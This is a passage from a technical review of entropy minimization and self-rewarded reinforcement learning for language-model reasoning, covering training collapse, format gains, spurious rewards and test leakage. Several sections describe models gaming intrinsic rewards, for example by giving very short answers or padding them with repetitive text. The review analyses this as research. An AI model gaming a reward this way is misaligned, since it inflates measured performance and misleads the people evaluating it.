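Such an audit would need to compare full distributions as well as ranks. Meng and colleagues computed their main results using only the most probable tokens, just enough to cover 70% of the probability. RL's changes remained sparse when they removed this cut-off, but for EM the cut-off could hide sharpening. If training raised a token's probability from 0.75 to 0.99, both truncated distributions would contain only that token, and the measured change would be zero.

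## What happens when confidence keeps rising

Gao and colleagues found that training a model to be more certain improves its answers at first, but that longer training makes them worse. They repeated their training with 16 random seeds and tracked the entropy loss and the average score on four mathematics tests. By about step 10, the loss was low and the score was at its peak. As training continued, the loss kept falling and the score fell too.

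The paper calls this overconfidence and takes it, together with the shift in logits, as evidence that entropy minimization shapes a model's distribution and isn't really a way of learning. The curve shows that lower entropy stops helping at some point. But its second half doesn't fit easily with the idea that training only sharpens the model, because performance should level off under simple kinds of sharpening.

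### Where sharpening alone would end

If entropy minimization adjusted the logits at each position separately, longer training would bring the model closer to greedy decoding, and its score would level off at the base model's greedy score. The score could peak before then if a little randomness helps, but it would not keep falling.

Majority-vote training has a similar end point. By Theorem 1 of He and colleagues, the model settles on its most frequent initial answer to each problem. Suppose 25% of a base model's samples are correct, and its most frequent answer is correct on 40% of the problems. Training should then raise accuracy from 25% to 40% and hold it there. Accuracy could fall to zero only if the most frequent answer were wrong on every problem.

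Scores can still fall to zero in real training. In one experiment, He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, rewarded those that reached the majority result, and then made 1,024 updates without recomputing the rewards. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while the scores on three sets of competition problems dropped to zero. Besides strengthening existing preferences, the training damaged the model's answers to problems it never trained on, which is possible because all problems share the same weights.

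### The same puzzle in image classifiers

Researchers had already seen this rise and fall in image classifiers. *COME* (2024) describes classifiers whose accuracy improves briefly under entropy minimization and then drops until they reach a trivial solution. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause by running Tent for up to 50,000 updates. They tracked the embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes for each image before it assigns a class.

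Entropy minimization pulled the embeddings into tighter clusters. Accuracy first rose while the clusters stayed close to the embeddings of the original training images, then fell as the clusters drifted away. The clusters tightened in both phases in more than 98% of cases, so tightness alone couldn't be used to distinguish the phases. Drift was more informative, and in the second phase its correlation with the change in accuracy was −0.79.

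A second experiment tested the usual explanation for Tent, that confident predictions tend to be correct. Press and colleagues removed every image that the classifier initially got right, 45% of the set, and adapted it only on the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.50%, compared with 12.38% when they removed nothing. It rose by 7.88% even when they removed every image whose correct class was among the classifier's top ten guesses. The classifier can't have improved mainly by becoming surer of correct predictions, since it initially made none on the images it adapted to.

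### Several ways to fail

In the broadest test on language models, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five intrinsic rewards, tuning the settings for each, and tested it on AIME and AMC competition problems. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training with correct answers. After that, its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the temperature, batch size, number of samples or penalty for diverging from the base model mostly affected when this happened. With the most stable combination they found, it happened after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

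The five rewards failed in different ways.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Average token entropy | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so a model rewarded for that probability can increase its reward by leaving out intermediate steps. Shortening answers in this way is an extreme form of sharpening, because the most probable complete text may well be short.

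Averaging entropy over tokens creates the opposite incentive. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.30 nats. If the model adds 300 tokens of repeated text at 0.01 nats each, the average falls to 33/400, or about 0.08 nats, although the mathematics in the answer is unchanged.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the decline they saw happened because the token distributions became too narrow. Padding doesn't explain it, at least not directly. Their loss is also an average over tokens, but its gradient treats the sampled text as fixed, so training doesn't reward the model for writing text that is easier to predict.

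He et al. call collapse inevitable, but "usual" would be a safer word given the results in their own appendix. Training on self-certainty stayed stable there with every number of samples per problem they tried, though it hardly improved the model. In majority-vote training, some Qwen models with extra training in mathematics or reasoning didn't collapse during the run.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently found a similar pattern in *No Free Lunch*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems with self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards. Scores generally rose for up to about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below where they had started. They found that most of the early gain came from better instruction-following. They also found that transitional words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which models use to question or extend a line of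 reasoning, became rarer during training. This is consistent with the decline but doesn't establish that losing the words caused it. Their Qwen2.5-Math model, however, kept improving throughout training. Gao and colleagues saw a peak at step 10 in a model from the same family, but they used direct gradient descent and a much higher learning rate, so the step counts aren't directly comparable.

### Training on the wrong answers

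He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time, for 100 passes each, because averages over a test set can't show whether training corrects individual mistakes. The greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong on 22 problems, became right on two and became wrong on one. On the problem where it became wrong, the most confident sample alternated between correct and incorrect.

He and colleagues conclude that training amplifies a model's preferences rather than correcting them. Their result gives some support for this, but the sample is small. Three of 25 problems flipped, which would not be very surprising if the true share were 3% or 30%. The count also records only whether the answer was right, so it misses switches from one wrong answer to another.

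The next experiment is harder to explain as simple amplification. The model was trained separately on each of six problems where its most confident sample was mostly wrong. It became more certain of its mistakes, yet its greedy answers to two other problems, which it never saw in training, changed from wrong to right.

These two test problems were the same two that had flipped to correct in the earlier experiment. The model was probably close to solving them already, so almost any training that raised its confidence might have been enough. We can't tell from two problems how often training on mistakes helps. But the model can't have copied the right answers from the training problems, because it was getting those wrong. The gain also can't come from a change of temperature alone, which never alters a greedy answer.

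A larger version of the experiment gave a similar result. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the most frequent of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They trained the model to agree with its own majority answers. One or two of the majority answers were right in a few early steps, but none were right after step 100. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still went up.

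This resembles what Press and colleagues found with misclassified images. In both cases, the training signal was almost entirely wrong on the training examples, yet performance on other examples improved. The model must have improved at something general, such as finishing the calculation or stating the result clearly. Sharpening could still explain this, but only if it sharpened behaviour that many problems share.

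### Why more problems make it worse

He et al. found that training on majority votes makes a model less reliable as the amount of data grows, the reverse of most kinds of training. They trained on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. The model stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three seeds, and each time the model stayed stable with 32 problems and collapsed with 512.

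Every run had the same number of steps, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training on the smallest set also changed the model least. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize its answers to a few problems through small local changes, while a large set forces it to change its general behaviour.

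A simpler difference between the methods may also explain why Gao and colleagues' model declined after ten steps on a single problem, while 600 steps of GRPO on 32 problems did no harm. GRPO compares the eight answers to each problem with each other, so once they all agree, they get the same reward and the problem stops contributing to the update. The model soon reaches agreement on nearly all 32 problems, and training nearly stops. The entropy loss that Gao and colleagues used continues to change the model as long as any entropy remains.

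The results on small sets also help explain why confidence and accuracy rose together in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. The paper plots both during training for a Qwen mathematics model on 83 AMC problems and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Each model trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. He et al. likewise trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and scores rose and then stabilized on both those problems and AIME 2024.

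### How problems pull on each other

If training only sharpened the model toward its initial answer on each problem, the number of problems shouldn't matter. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes the effect of the number of problems to the way they influence each other through shared weights.

Ding starts with *N* problems that each have two possible answers, "+" and "−". The model's preference on problem *i* is the logit

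$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem and *v* affects all of them. In a real model, *v* might be a bias toward short answers or toward a favourite number. The strength of the coupling is λ. If the model takes three samples and rewards the majority, the average push on a problem is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where *p* is the probability of "+". The push is positive if *p* is above one half and negative if it is below, so each problem moves toward the answer it already favours. With learning rate η, training then changes the logits at the rate

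$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term is ordinary sharpening. It shrinks as *N* grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the updates. The second term moves every problem in the same direction, and it doesn't shrink.

If half the problems lean toward "+" and half toward "−", the average push is zero and the second term vanishes. Random sampling soon upsets this balance a little. As long as most problems are undecided, with *p* between about 0.21 and 0.79, a small common shift feeds on itself. Once problems are more certain than that, they damp it. The outcome therefore depends on whether the problems make up their minds before the common shift takes over, and with more problems, each one takes longer. Collapse sets in once *N* passes a critical value of roughly

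$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2}\cdot\frac{-\ln\delta}{\ln F^* - \ln F(a)}$$

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, *a* is the initial strength of preference, and $F^*$ is the largest value of the push, about 0.096.

Simulations agreed with the formula. With λ = 0.1 and an initial preference of about 62% for one answer, the critical number was 536. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% below that number, but above it every problem ended up with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Halving λ multiplied the critical number by between four and five. It is a coincidence that 536 is so close to the sizes He and colleagues tested, since nobody has measured λ in their model.

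Coupling can also protect a model from collapse. If becoming more certain on one problem makes the model more certain of its existing answers on others, it settles on all its answers sooner and the common shift has less time to grow. In the theory, strong enough coupling of this kind prevents collapse regardless of the number of problems.

Ding tested the mechanism on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, Ding also ran the network on the digits with the two halves swapped and subtracted the second output from the first, which cancels anything that pushes all answers the same way. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back in, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias it happened in nearly every run. This is good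 causal evidence because the experiment removed and restored the suspected cause.

The theory is much weaker at predicting collapse. One network looked almost free of risk before training, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The best predictor was right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. Ding didn't test any pretrained language model, so the theory's explanation of He and colleagues' results is still a hypothesis.

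Entropy minimization can push an image classifier that already overuses one label to give that label to almost every image. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, tested a classifier with 1,000 classes on photographs with artificial fog. Before any adaptation, it labelled 25.5% of them "geyser", although only 0.2% showed one. After entropy minimization, it labelled 99.3% of them "geyser". Another classifier, trained on tissue images from one hospital, labelled as normal 85% of the images from a second hospital, although about half showed tumours. Entropy minimization raised this to 100%.

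Nielen and colleagues prevented the collapse by giving each predicted class equal weight in the loss. Ding tried a related remedy, adding a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced overall. The Transformer stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the sums.

### Collapse as a measure of the base model

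Models differ greatly in how long they train before failing. In majority-vote training by He and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of Qwen trained on a larger model's reasoning remained stable throughout. The researchers measure this with the Model Collapse Step, the first step at which reward accuracy, the share of answers given the correct reward, falls below 1%.

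Reward accuracy can be misleading at higher values. Suppose three of eight answers agree on a wrong result, one is right, and the other four are wrong in different ways. Majority voting wrongly rewards the three that agree and wrongly denies the right one a reward, but it correctly gives the other four nothing, so reward accuracy is 50%. If all eight answers later agree on the wrong result, reward accuracy drops to zero, although the model has lost only one correct answer. The 1% threshold avoids most of this problem because a model can reach it only by being almost uniformly wrong.

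Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from reinforcement learning with correct answers. The timing of collapse predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and measuring it took less than a fifth of the tokens needed to run that reinforcement learning on all seven models. He et al. also say the measure requires no correct answers. Training a model until it collapses doesn't require them, but reward accuracy as they define it does, because checking whether a reward was deserved requires knowing the correct answer.

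He et al. interpret late collapse as a sign that the base model's confidence matches its correctness well. This is plausible, but some of their results fit it poorly. Qwen3-1.7B collapsed later than the larger Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama collapsed about 40 steps later than an 8-billion-parameter version. The researchers think larger models may be more sensitive to wrong rewards. If so, the Model Collapse Step depends on more than how well confidence tracks correctness.

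### Whether a falling score means nothing was learned

A falling loss with a falling score isn't enough to support the inference that Gao and colleagues draw from their curve, because it is also the standard sign of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data ever more closely and gets worse on new data. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) gives an example from networks that learn artificial languages from example strings. The networks' original training runs stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the data, and when the commentators let training continue, performance on new strings deteriorated. The decline shows that the training objective was flawed, but not that the networks had learned nothing before it began.

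Unlike ordinary overfitting, collapse under intrinsic rewards gets worse with more training problems. It is closer to reward gaming, in which a model raises its reward in ways that don't serve the reward's purpose. The very short answers and the repetitive text are clear cases. But a model can game a reward after learning something useful from it, so the curve can show only that confidence is an imperfect proxy for correctness.

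Training with correct answers can also make a model more confident in wrong answers. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) measured a model's entropy at the most critical tokens during such training. Entropy fell in both right and wrong answers, and by the end it was lower in the wrong ones. Few people would say that training with correct answers teaches a model nothing, so growing confidence in wrong answers isn't enough to show that entropy minimization teaches nothing.

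Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested directly whether rising confidence is what does the damage. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with correct answers, with majority votes, and with majority votes from which they had removed the wrong ones. Ordinary majority-vote training improved the models and then ruined them, and the votes became steadily less accurate before the sharp drop. With the wrong votes removed, performance stayed stable, although the models were still training on their own majority results. The harm therefore came mainly from reinforcing errors. (Removing the wrong votes requires an answer key, so this is a diagnosis and not an unsupervised remedy.)

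*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In ordinary majority-vote training, reward accuracy fell to about 0.4 as the model's answers converged on wrong ones. When the model also learned to verify answers, reward accuracy stayed near 0.8.

Wrong votes alone aren't enough to cause collapse, because the 32 problems with wrong majorities didn't cause it. The two results are compatible if errors cause collapse only when there are enough of them, on enough different problems, to push the shared weights in a common direction. Nobody has tested this by varying the number of wrong votes and the number of problems separately.

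## Other explanations for the gains: answer format, leaked test questions and weak baselines

Training a language model to be less certain can raise its test score about as much as training it to be more certain. A fall in entropy therefore doesn't prove that sharpening caused a gain. Part of the gain may come from fixing faults in the base model's answers, which almost any training would do.

### Raising entropy also helps

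*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* is mostly about training on a single problem with a known answer, the same sail problem that Gao and colleagues later used. Its loss includes a small term that rewards higher entropy, a common way to keep a model trying varied solutions. Training with this term alone raised the MATH-500 score of the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 39.8 to 63.4. (The paper's headline gain of 27.4 points is measured from a lower baseline of 36.0.) Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a small Llama model showed similar improvements.

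Gao and colleagues credit this work with first observing that "simply optimizing the entropy loss" improves reasoning, but they don't mention that it pushed entropy in the opposite direction.

Tianle Wang, of the Miao Lab at CityU, reproduced the result using the original code. The score rose from 39.8 to 63.8 by step 60. Wang also found that the sampling temperature used in the test could not explain the gain, because at different stages of training the model did better under greedy decoding than at a temperature of 0.6.

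Greedy decoding also rules out the simplest explanation of how training to raise entropy works, which is that it acts directly on the logits at each position. Adjusting the logits that way would reverse the pushes worked out earlier. One step would change probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23, so the greedy answer would stay the same. A gain of 24 points under greedy decoding must therefore come from side effects on shared weights.

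One of the paper's examples suggests that those side effects fixed a tendency to repeat text without answering. Asked for the roots of a cubic equation, the untrained model copied out the question, wrote "Highlight" over and over and never gave an answer. A model that fails like this can gain many points just by stopping the repetition and finishing its answer.

In another experiment, the team trained with the full loss but gave the sail problem an absurd answer, 929725. The model never produced that number, so every attempt earned zero reward, and only the loss terms that ignore correctness could affect it. It scored 64.4 on MATH-500, about the same as with the entropy term alone, compared with 74.8 when trained with the dataset's own answer of 12.8. So about 24 of the 35 points gained on MATH-500 didn't require a reward. On the much harder AIME 2024, however, the entropy term alone raised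 the score only from 7.5 to 8.8, while the full loss raised it to 17.5. The paper compares the gain from the entropy term to the gain from rewarding answer format alone. If training on the entropy term alone continues, accuracy falls to zero.

### How to split a gain

Many grading programs look for the final answer inside a box, which the model is prompted to add with a typesetting command. A model can score higher by learning to box its answers, even if it gets no better at mathematics.

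Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, separates the two effects by marking the same texts twice. A strict program looks for the answer where public grading code expects it, and a more lenient one accepts an answer wherever the text clearly states it. The reported gain then splits into two parts:

$$g_{\text{strict}} = g_{\text{lenient}} + D$$

Each *g* is the accuracy measured by one of the programs after training, minus the accuracy it measured before. The remainder *D* is the format gain.

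In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an intrinsic reward and sorted its answers to the MATH-500 problems by whether the result was right and whether the format was right. An answer scored only if both were.

| Training steps | Right result, right format | Right result, wrong format | All right results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

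In the first 20 steps, the score rose by 28 problems, while the number of right results fell by two. The format gain is therefore 28 − (−2) = 30 problems, more than the whole reported gain. By step 40, the score had almost returned to its starting value, and the model was getting 30 fewer problems right. (The paper gives the last total as 235, apparently because its table swaps the totals for right and wrong answers.) Zhang and colleagues explain that training shortened the answers, so the model reached the box before it hit the length limit.

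Lyu applied the method to models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning with correct answers. One 7-billion-parameter model gained 30.6 points on science questions from ARC-Challenge when a strict program read its answers and 9.8 when a lenient one did, so 20.8 points of the gain came from format. Format made up 82% of the reported gain across four such models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The figure was 77% when other language models replaced the lenient program in reading the answers.

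These percentages don't carry over directly to entropy minimization on mathematics tests. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the models in Lyu's study already boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that the lenient program could read, and the format gain was close to zero. For a 32-billion-parameter model with a different training recipe, format explained only about 2% of the gain on the multiple-choice tests. The measured gain also depends on the grading program. One program found a gain of 30.6 points on ARC-Challenge, but on the same texts another public program found a gain of 1.0 and a third found a loss of 1.8.

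Marking each text with both programs also can't separate learning to finish from learning to answer better, because neither program can give credit when a model never reaches an answer. In a pilot with a different prompt, Lyu found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stated no readable answer in 45% of its responses to a general-knowledge test, and that most of the gain in the lenient program's scores came from stating an answer at all. A fuller breakdown would therefore count unfinished texts separately. We could then give the base model more room to finish, or ask it for a final answer when it runs out of space, and see how many of those problems it gets right.

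### Weak baselines

A gain can also look large because researchers measured the baseline badly. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, three of them about confidence rewards, and compared the reported scores for models before training with official or standardized ones. Most of the papers reported much lower baselines. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the original model's official or standardized score. Chandak and colleagues attribute the low baselines to poor answer parsing, unsuitable temperatures, short length limits and prompts without worked examples.

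This comparison is also imperfect because it takes the trained model's score from one set-up and the base model's from another, and a better set-up might raise both. A fair test would run each model under its own best settings, which requires the trained model's weights or at least its outputs.

Most of the difference in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores comes from whether the prompt uses a chat template, a fixed wrapper of special markers. Instruction-tuned models are trained to work with these markers, but base models have had little training on them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2 without it, using greedy decoding both times. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the same model's score by 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt.

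Gao and colleagues started from 53.0, close to the score with the template, and reached 78.8. Their gain would be 6.6 points instead of 25.8 if measured from 72.2, the score Wu and colleagues got from the untrained model without the template. This is a rough estimate, because 78.8 is a peak score from a different set-up, and the trained model might also do better without the template. The three variants that Agarwal and colleagues trained scored between 67.2 and 70.8 on the same test, slightly below the untrained model's 72.2.

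### Random rewards

A useful control here would be a training run that changes the weights but carries no information about which answers are right or confident. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried several candidates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points when answers were rewarded at random, 24.1 when incorrect answers were rewarded, and 13.8 when any answer in a box was rewarded. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, according to the paper's 2026 version.

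Random rewards should cancel out on average, since they raise and lower every answer's probability equally often. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. Let *r* be the token's new probability divided by its old one. With the usual limit of 20% and random rewards, the average push on the token is proportional to

$$G(r) = \begin{cases} +\mu & r < 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.8 \le r \le 1.2 \\ -\mu & r > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

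where μ is a positive constant. The rule pulls a probability back when it strays too far in either direction. But for a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Such a token can only get the upward correction. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so the two corrections are balanced.

Random rewards under GRPO tend to strengthen tokens that are already very likely, much as entropy minimization does, so they are not a neutral control. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good options. GRPO moved the model toward whichever option was more likely at the start, while a simpler algorithm did not.

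The bias may strengthen Qwen's habit of writing out Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and accuracy rose along with it. If this explains the gain, training really changed how the model works, but only by making it use an existing method more often.

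Writing code can't explain all of the gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that correct rewards made Qwen2.5-7B use less code on logic puzzles. It also found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although that model almost never writes code. The match between a model and a task seems to matter more than any particular behavior.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, considers the dispute unresolved. It lists the clipping bias, leaked test questions and the general strength of the model as possible causes of the gains. One objection to the clipping explanation is that the bias may be too small to carry a signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, and that low entropy can also lock in poor solutions.

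### Leaked test questions

The web text used for pretraining can include test questions and their solutions. To look for such leaks, Wu and colleagues gave models the beginning of a question and had them continue it. One MATH-500 question is about how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given the first 40% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. A Llama model wrote a different question.

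Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the rest for 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

The table compares these results with the gains Gao and colleagues report. The template scores for AMC and Minerva come from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the extended version of the study. The two teams may have used different sets of AMC problems.

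| Test | Questions completed from 60% (%) | Base score with template | Base score without | Reported gain from entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 72.2 | 25.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 37.3 | 53.0 | 26.2 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 9.2 | 14.7 | 24.3 |

The gain on Minerva is nearly as large as on MATH-500, even though the model could complete only about one Minerva question in 270. If leaked questions were the main cause, the gain on Minerva should be much smaller. The template also explains little of the Minerva gain, because leaving it out adds only 5.5 points. Minerva is therefore a better test than MATH-500 of real improvement, though someone would first have to mark the answers twice to rule out a gain from answer format.

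To see whether spurious rewards work on problems that can't have leaked, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates them. Their RandomCalculation set contains arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps, built from whole numbers up to 100 and from their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often have many decimals, so the team gave partial credit for coming close:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},\,1\Big)$$

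Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the correct answer. If the model answers 100.4 when the correct answer is 100, it loses 0.2 for the absolute error and 0.002 for the relative error, so it scores 0.798.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards and eventually surpassed the base model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones caused performance to collapse.

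Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards only help the model retrieve memorized answers. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because long calculations differ from competition problems in more ways than being new. The model is often unsure of the next digit in a calculation, with typical probabilities near 0.5, where the clipping rule has little effect. By the same reasoning, random rewards should also strengthen an answer the model worked out itself, as long as it was confident. A fairer test would use new problems on which the base model is as confident as it is on MATH-500.

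*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for the layers that trigger recall of memorized answers. To choose its examples, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But the model can also start getting a question right because it has stopped rambling or begun putting its answer in the required box, so this choice assumes part of what the study sets out to show.

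None of these experiments used entropy minimization to train a model on RandomCalculation, which would be a useful test. A leaked answer is already in the base model, so recalling it more reliably adds no new knowledge. If the gains came from such recall, that would undermine the claim that entropy minimization improves reasoning.

### Differences between base models

Gao and colleagues applied entropy minimization to several models. The table gives the average score over their six tests.

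| Model | Before | Trained on one problem | Trained on many problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2 | 51.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3 | 49.8 | 47.2 |

The figures in the paper's text match neither these averages nor the averages over the four mathematics tests. In the text, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improves from 43.1 to 44.5, but in the table its average falls slightly. Its average on the mathematics tests alone, calculated from the table, rises from 51.0 to 51.6, so this model probably barely changed.

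Gao and colleagues suggest that the base model's reasoning ability limits the gain. That fits Llama but not the Qwen models, or at least not well. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the highest starting score and gained nothing, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the lowest and gained the most. Oddly for a model built for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started below Llama, scoring 11.0 against 21.3 on Minerva and 1.0 against 7.6 on the logic puzzles. Scores this low suggest that the model was failing to present its answers properly, in which case it could easily gain many points by correcting the format.

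The Llama model in this comparison may not be a pure base model either. It scored 49.0 on MATH-500 before training, while Wu and colleagues measured 1.6 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 43.6 for the instruction-tuned version. If Gao and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version, the model's small gain could reflect instruction tuning as much as any difference between Llama and Qwen.

To find out what instruction tuning changes, Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture on self-certainty. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights improved considerably. Their average entropy per token started between 0.49 and 0.83. The 20% mixture, which started at 0.44, and the instruction-tuned model, which started at 0.38, hardly improved.

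They conclude that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit. But adding instruction-tuned weights probably also makes a model better at following the required format, so this experiment doesn't show whether training stopped helping because the mixtures had too little entropy left to remove or too few format errors left to fix. Training each mixture to raise entropy instead could help separate these explanations. If that training also stopped helping at around 20%, format would be the more likely cause.

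### A model trained on clean data

In the version of *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Gao and colleagues addressed the concern that leaked test questions explain the gains. They pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data strictly filtered to remove test material. The abstract reports that entropy minimization on one problem still produced "substantial performance gains" in mathematics, logic and coding, but it gives no scores.

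If the filtering worked, leaked questions can't fully explain the gains. The Minerva results already suggested this. How much we can learn about reasoning from the new model depends on the size of its gains and on how the team measured its baseline. A newly pretrained model is especially likely to ramble, miss the requested format or mishandle a chat template, and removing test questions from its training data doesn't prevent that.

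## Whether the base model can match the gain with better sampling

Much of the doubt about entropy minimization comes from how badly the base model performed before training. To address this doubt, we can sample from the unchanged base model as well as possible. If it matches the trained model's score, training only made an existing ability easier to use. If it falls well short however we sample, sharpening becomes a much less likely explanation for the gain.

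### Giving the base model many attempts

Pass@*k* counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct. The standard estimate takes every selection of *k* answers from a pool of *n* independent answers and computes the fraction that contain a correct one. It is unbiased (right on average) because any *k* of the *n* answers are *k* independent attempts. If *k* equals *n*, there is only one selection, so the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1 and depends heavily on luck. It is therefore better to draw many more answers than the largest *k* of interest.

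Suppose a test has two problems, which the base model solves with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.01, so its pass@1 is 0.305. A fully sharpened model always solves the first problem and never the second, so its pass@1 is 0.5. Its extra attempts all repeat the same answers, so its pass@256 is also 0.5, while the base model's is about 0.96. The base model scores higher once each model gets four or more attempts.

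Yue and colleagues made this comparison for reinforcement learning (RL) in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They found that RL improved accuracy on a single attempt but often reduced the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Matrenok, Menet and colleagues explain that gains from sharpening are concentrated at small numbers of attempts and fade as the number grows. They write that gains that persist with many attempts suggest the model succeeds on a wider range of problems, but don't prove that it has found strategies outside the base model's distribution.

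Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that 200 steps of RL with checked answers raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma treats this as decisive for that set-up and cancelled a longer training run because of it. But the test had only 30 problems, so pass@64 fell by just one problem, from 20 solved to 19. A problem with a success rate of one in 64 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so two runs of the same model could easily differ by one. The ten problems the base model never solved also stayed unsolved after training, which is more informative, although zero out of ten is compatible with training making as many as one in four such problems solvable.

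An RL-trained model's pass@*k* curve does not always fall below the base model's as *k* grows. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary RL gave unstable results at pass@256, but that training on problems near the limit of the model's ability often improved pass@*k* at both small and large *k*.

All of these models learned from checked answers. A pass@k curve for a model trained on token entropy would be more relevant, but nobody seems to have published one. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* reports the closest result, which is for majority-vote training. That training generally improved pass@1, but on AIME 2024 it cut the pass@k of Qwen3-4B-Base from 35.5% to 14.9%, a loss of about six problems out of 30. When the reward was adapted to target pass@k, still without using correct answers, pass@k reached only 27.0%.

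Token-level entropy minimization may well narrow a model's answers in the same way, but low entropy doesn't always mean narrow answers. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) compared base models whose pretraining favoured either varied or precise predictions. The precise models had lower entropy and better pass@k curves in mathematics and coding, and their answers still varied enough to cover different solutions.

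### Limits of the test

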